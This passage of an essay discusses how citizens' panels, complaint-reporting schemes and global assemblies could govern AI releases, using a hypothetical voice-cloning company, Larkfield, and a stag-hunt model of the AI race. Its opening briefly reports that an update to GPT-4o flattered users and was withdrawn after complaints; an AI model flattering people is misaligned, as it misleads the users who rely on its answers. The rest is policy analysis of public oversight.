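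AI companies already learn from complaints, though haphazardly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after many users posted examples online. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem was easy to notice because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Examples of a fault that affected only patients with a rare speech disorder would probably never spread online this way.

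Larkfield could ask banks and a victims' charity to collect reports of calls that used copied voices. Suppose they normally receive about 200 a month. If Larkfield promised a review whenever the number reached 210, chance alone would trigger a review in about a quarter of months. With a threshold of 240, that would happen in less than 1% of months, provided the reports were independent. But an advertising campaign by the charity might also raise the number of reports without any increase in fraud, so reaching 240 should lead to an investigation, not an automatic shutdown of the model. Reports that reveal a clear danger, such as a working attack on a bank, would justify acting sooner.

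This mechanism works best for people who know which system they are dealing with. A pensioner usually can't tell whose model copied her grandson's voice, so a reporting system that covers only Larkfield's users would miss her. Individual reporting also leaves the administrator to identify patterns, whereas Cohen and Suzor want people who share a problem to be able to find one another and act together. If an outside administrator published the combined reports, with personal details removed, they could help people to organise, and a charity could use them to challenge the company.

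A citizens' panel could help with the review. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits before an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within them, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Larkfield's panel might agree beforehand that the company can suspend the model immediately if it finds a serious flaw, but must return to the panel before restoring it.

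### A citizens' council with federal contracts behind it

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes to give citizens power over AI through government contracts. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions for AI, and companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. The council would choose among texts from AI laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Members would receive a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years.

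The council would have more power than any panel a developer has yet convened, and the company wouldn't choose its members. Its three-month briefing would be far longer than the eight days that Zhang's assembly spent on AI. But a random council of 100 could still include no one from a small group. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would vet those materials and analyse the candidate texts. Critics would need some part in that work for the council's choice to be independent of government and industry.

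The proposal covers only how models behave, so the council couldn't block a release. Congress could perhaps adapt the idea by requiring any company that sells AI to the government to submit its most capable models to a citizens' panel before release. Frazier thinks few of the leading laboratories would give up such lucrative contracts, and that other large customers might adopt the same standards. This seems plausible for OpenAI or Google, but Larkfield, which sells speech aids to patients, could ignore the panel without losing business. On the Democracy Levels, the council would come close to L4 for federal purchasing but leave release decisions at L0.

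### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 23 September 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Landemore and Tang start from the problem that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

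Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who stays at his post gets 4 if everyone else stays and nothing otherwise, so he should stay only if he thinks there is more than a 3/4 chance that all the others will. With five other hunters, each 90% likely to stay independently of the rest, the chance is 0.9^5, or 59%, and he should go after the hare. If each is 95% likely to stay, the chance rises to 77%, and he should stay at his post. A small increase in trust can therefore save the hunt even if nobody can punish a deserter.

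Landemore and Tang think assurance of this kind requires both verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. The evaluators now working inside AI companies could provide some of the verification. But Landemore and Tang think evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An independent assembly could be the credible witness and might also be a better source for the thresholds.

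The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government thinks racing ahead alone is worth 5 and a shared slowdown only 4, it will race even when it is certain that everyone else will hold back. Assurance can't solve that problem, though an assembly might still change what the government's own voters want. A government might also doubt an assembly whose members live under rival governments that could pressure them. Citizens can't verify what happens inside a data centre, so the assembly's judgement would be only as credible as the evaluators who advised it.

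An assembly on the pace of AI would set limits meant for every developer, unlike a company's own consultation. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global citizens' assembly, with climate change as its first subject.

In an essay a month earlier, Landemore had proposed a quicker start, in which AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, followed by national assemblies, referendums where possible and a global assembly. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because it would leave out people who don't use the chatbots and would rely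 on biased models. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly partly because the companies whose power the constitution was meant to limit would run the first stage.

Landemore expects the constitution to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments can cite against those who violate it. That might work over decades, but it would do little to help someone stop a particular launch next month unless companies or legislators had already turned its principles into enforceable rules.

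### Reading one announcement

Larkfield launches the voice model and writes on its website, "We consulted 1,000 people and 40 experts before this release." A reader might assume that the company ran a national survey with a three-point margin of error and that a committee of specialists approved the launch. Then a journalist obtains the company's records and checks the nine features.

| Feature | What the journalist finds |
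|---|---|
| The question included not releasing | No. The 1,000 people chose between four warning sounds |
| Asked before the decision | No. The company had set the launch date in January and asked in March |
| Stated method of selection | No. All 1,000 were customers on the waiting list |
| Independent convener | No. The marketing team ran the survey |
| Full evidence | Partly. Twelve of the experts saw the 4% failure rate, and no customers did |
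| Effect fixed in advance | No |
| Record of changes | Partly. The company published the winning sound but not the advice it rejected |
| Right to challenge | No |
| Way to reopen | A promise to "keep listening" |

The experts had more influence than the customers. Twenty-eight of them tested the safeguards, and Larkfield lowered the number of voices a customer could copy in a day because of what they found. The other twelve joined a video call nine days before the launch. Three asked for a delay, and the company thanked them but did not delay the launch. Larkfield's announcement is accurate, and the consultation made its model somewhat safer.

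Larkfield could have run a much better consultation with 40 people instead of 1,000. An outside convener might have chosen 35 adults by lottery and five people at particular risk, shown them both failure rates, and asked whether to launch, wait or cancel. Larkfield would have promised beforehand to wait 90 days if more than half wanted that, and to answer any charity's objection before going ahead. Twenty-three of the 40 might then have voted to launch with a compensation fund. The company's announcement would cite fewer people and take a paragraph to explain, but readers could tell what the group had decided.

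Few readers will see a company's internal records, and checking all nine features takes time. A journalist who can ask the company only one question should ask which answer from the people it consulted would have changed its decision. The reply is more credible if the company committed to it before the consultation, since any company can say afterwards that strong opposition would have stopped a launch. Sometimes "none" is a reasonable reply, because a company that finds its model can break into banks shouldn't release it, however many people vote for release.

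Larkfield could say that 21 votes to wait would have delayed the launch by 90 days under the better consultation. It could truthfully say only that the model would have launched on the same day with a chime if more customers had preferred the chime in the consultation it announced.
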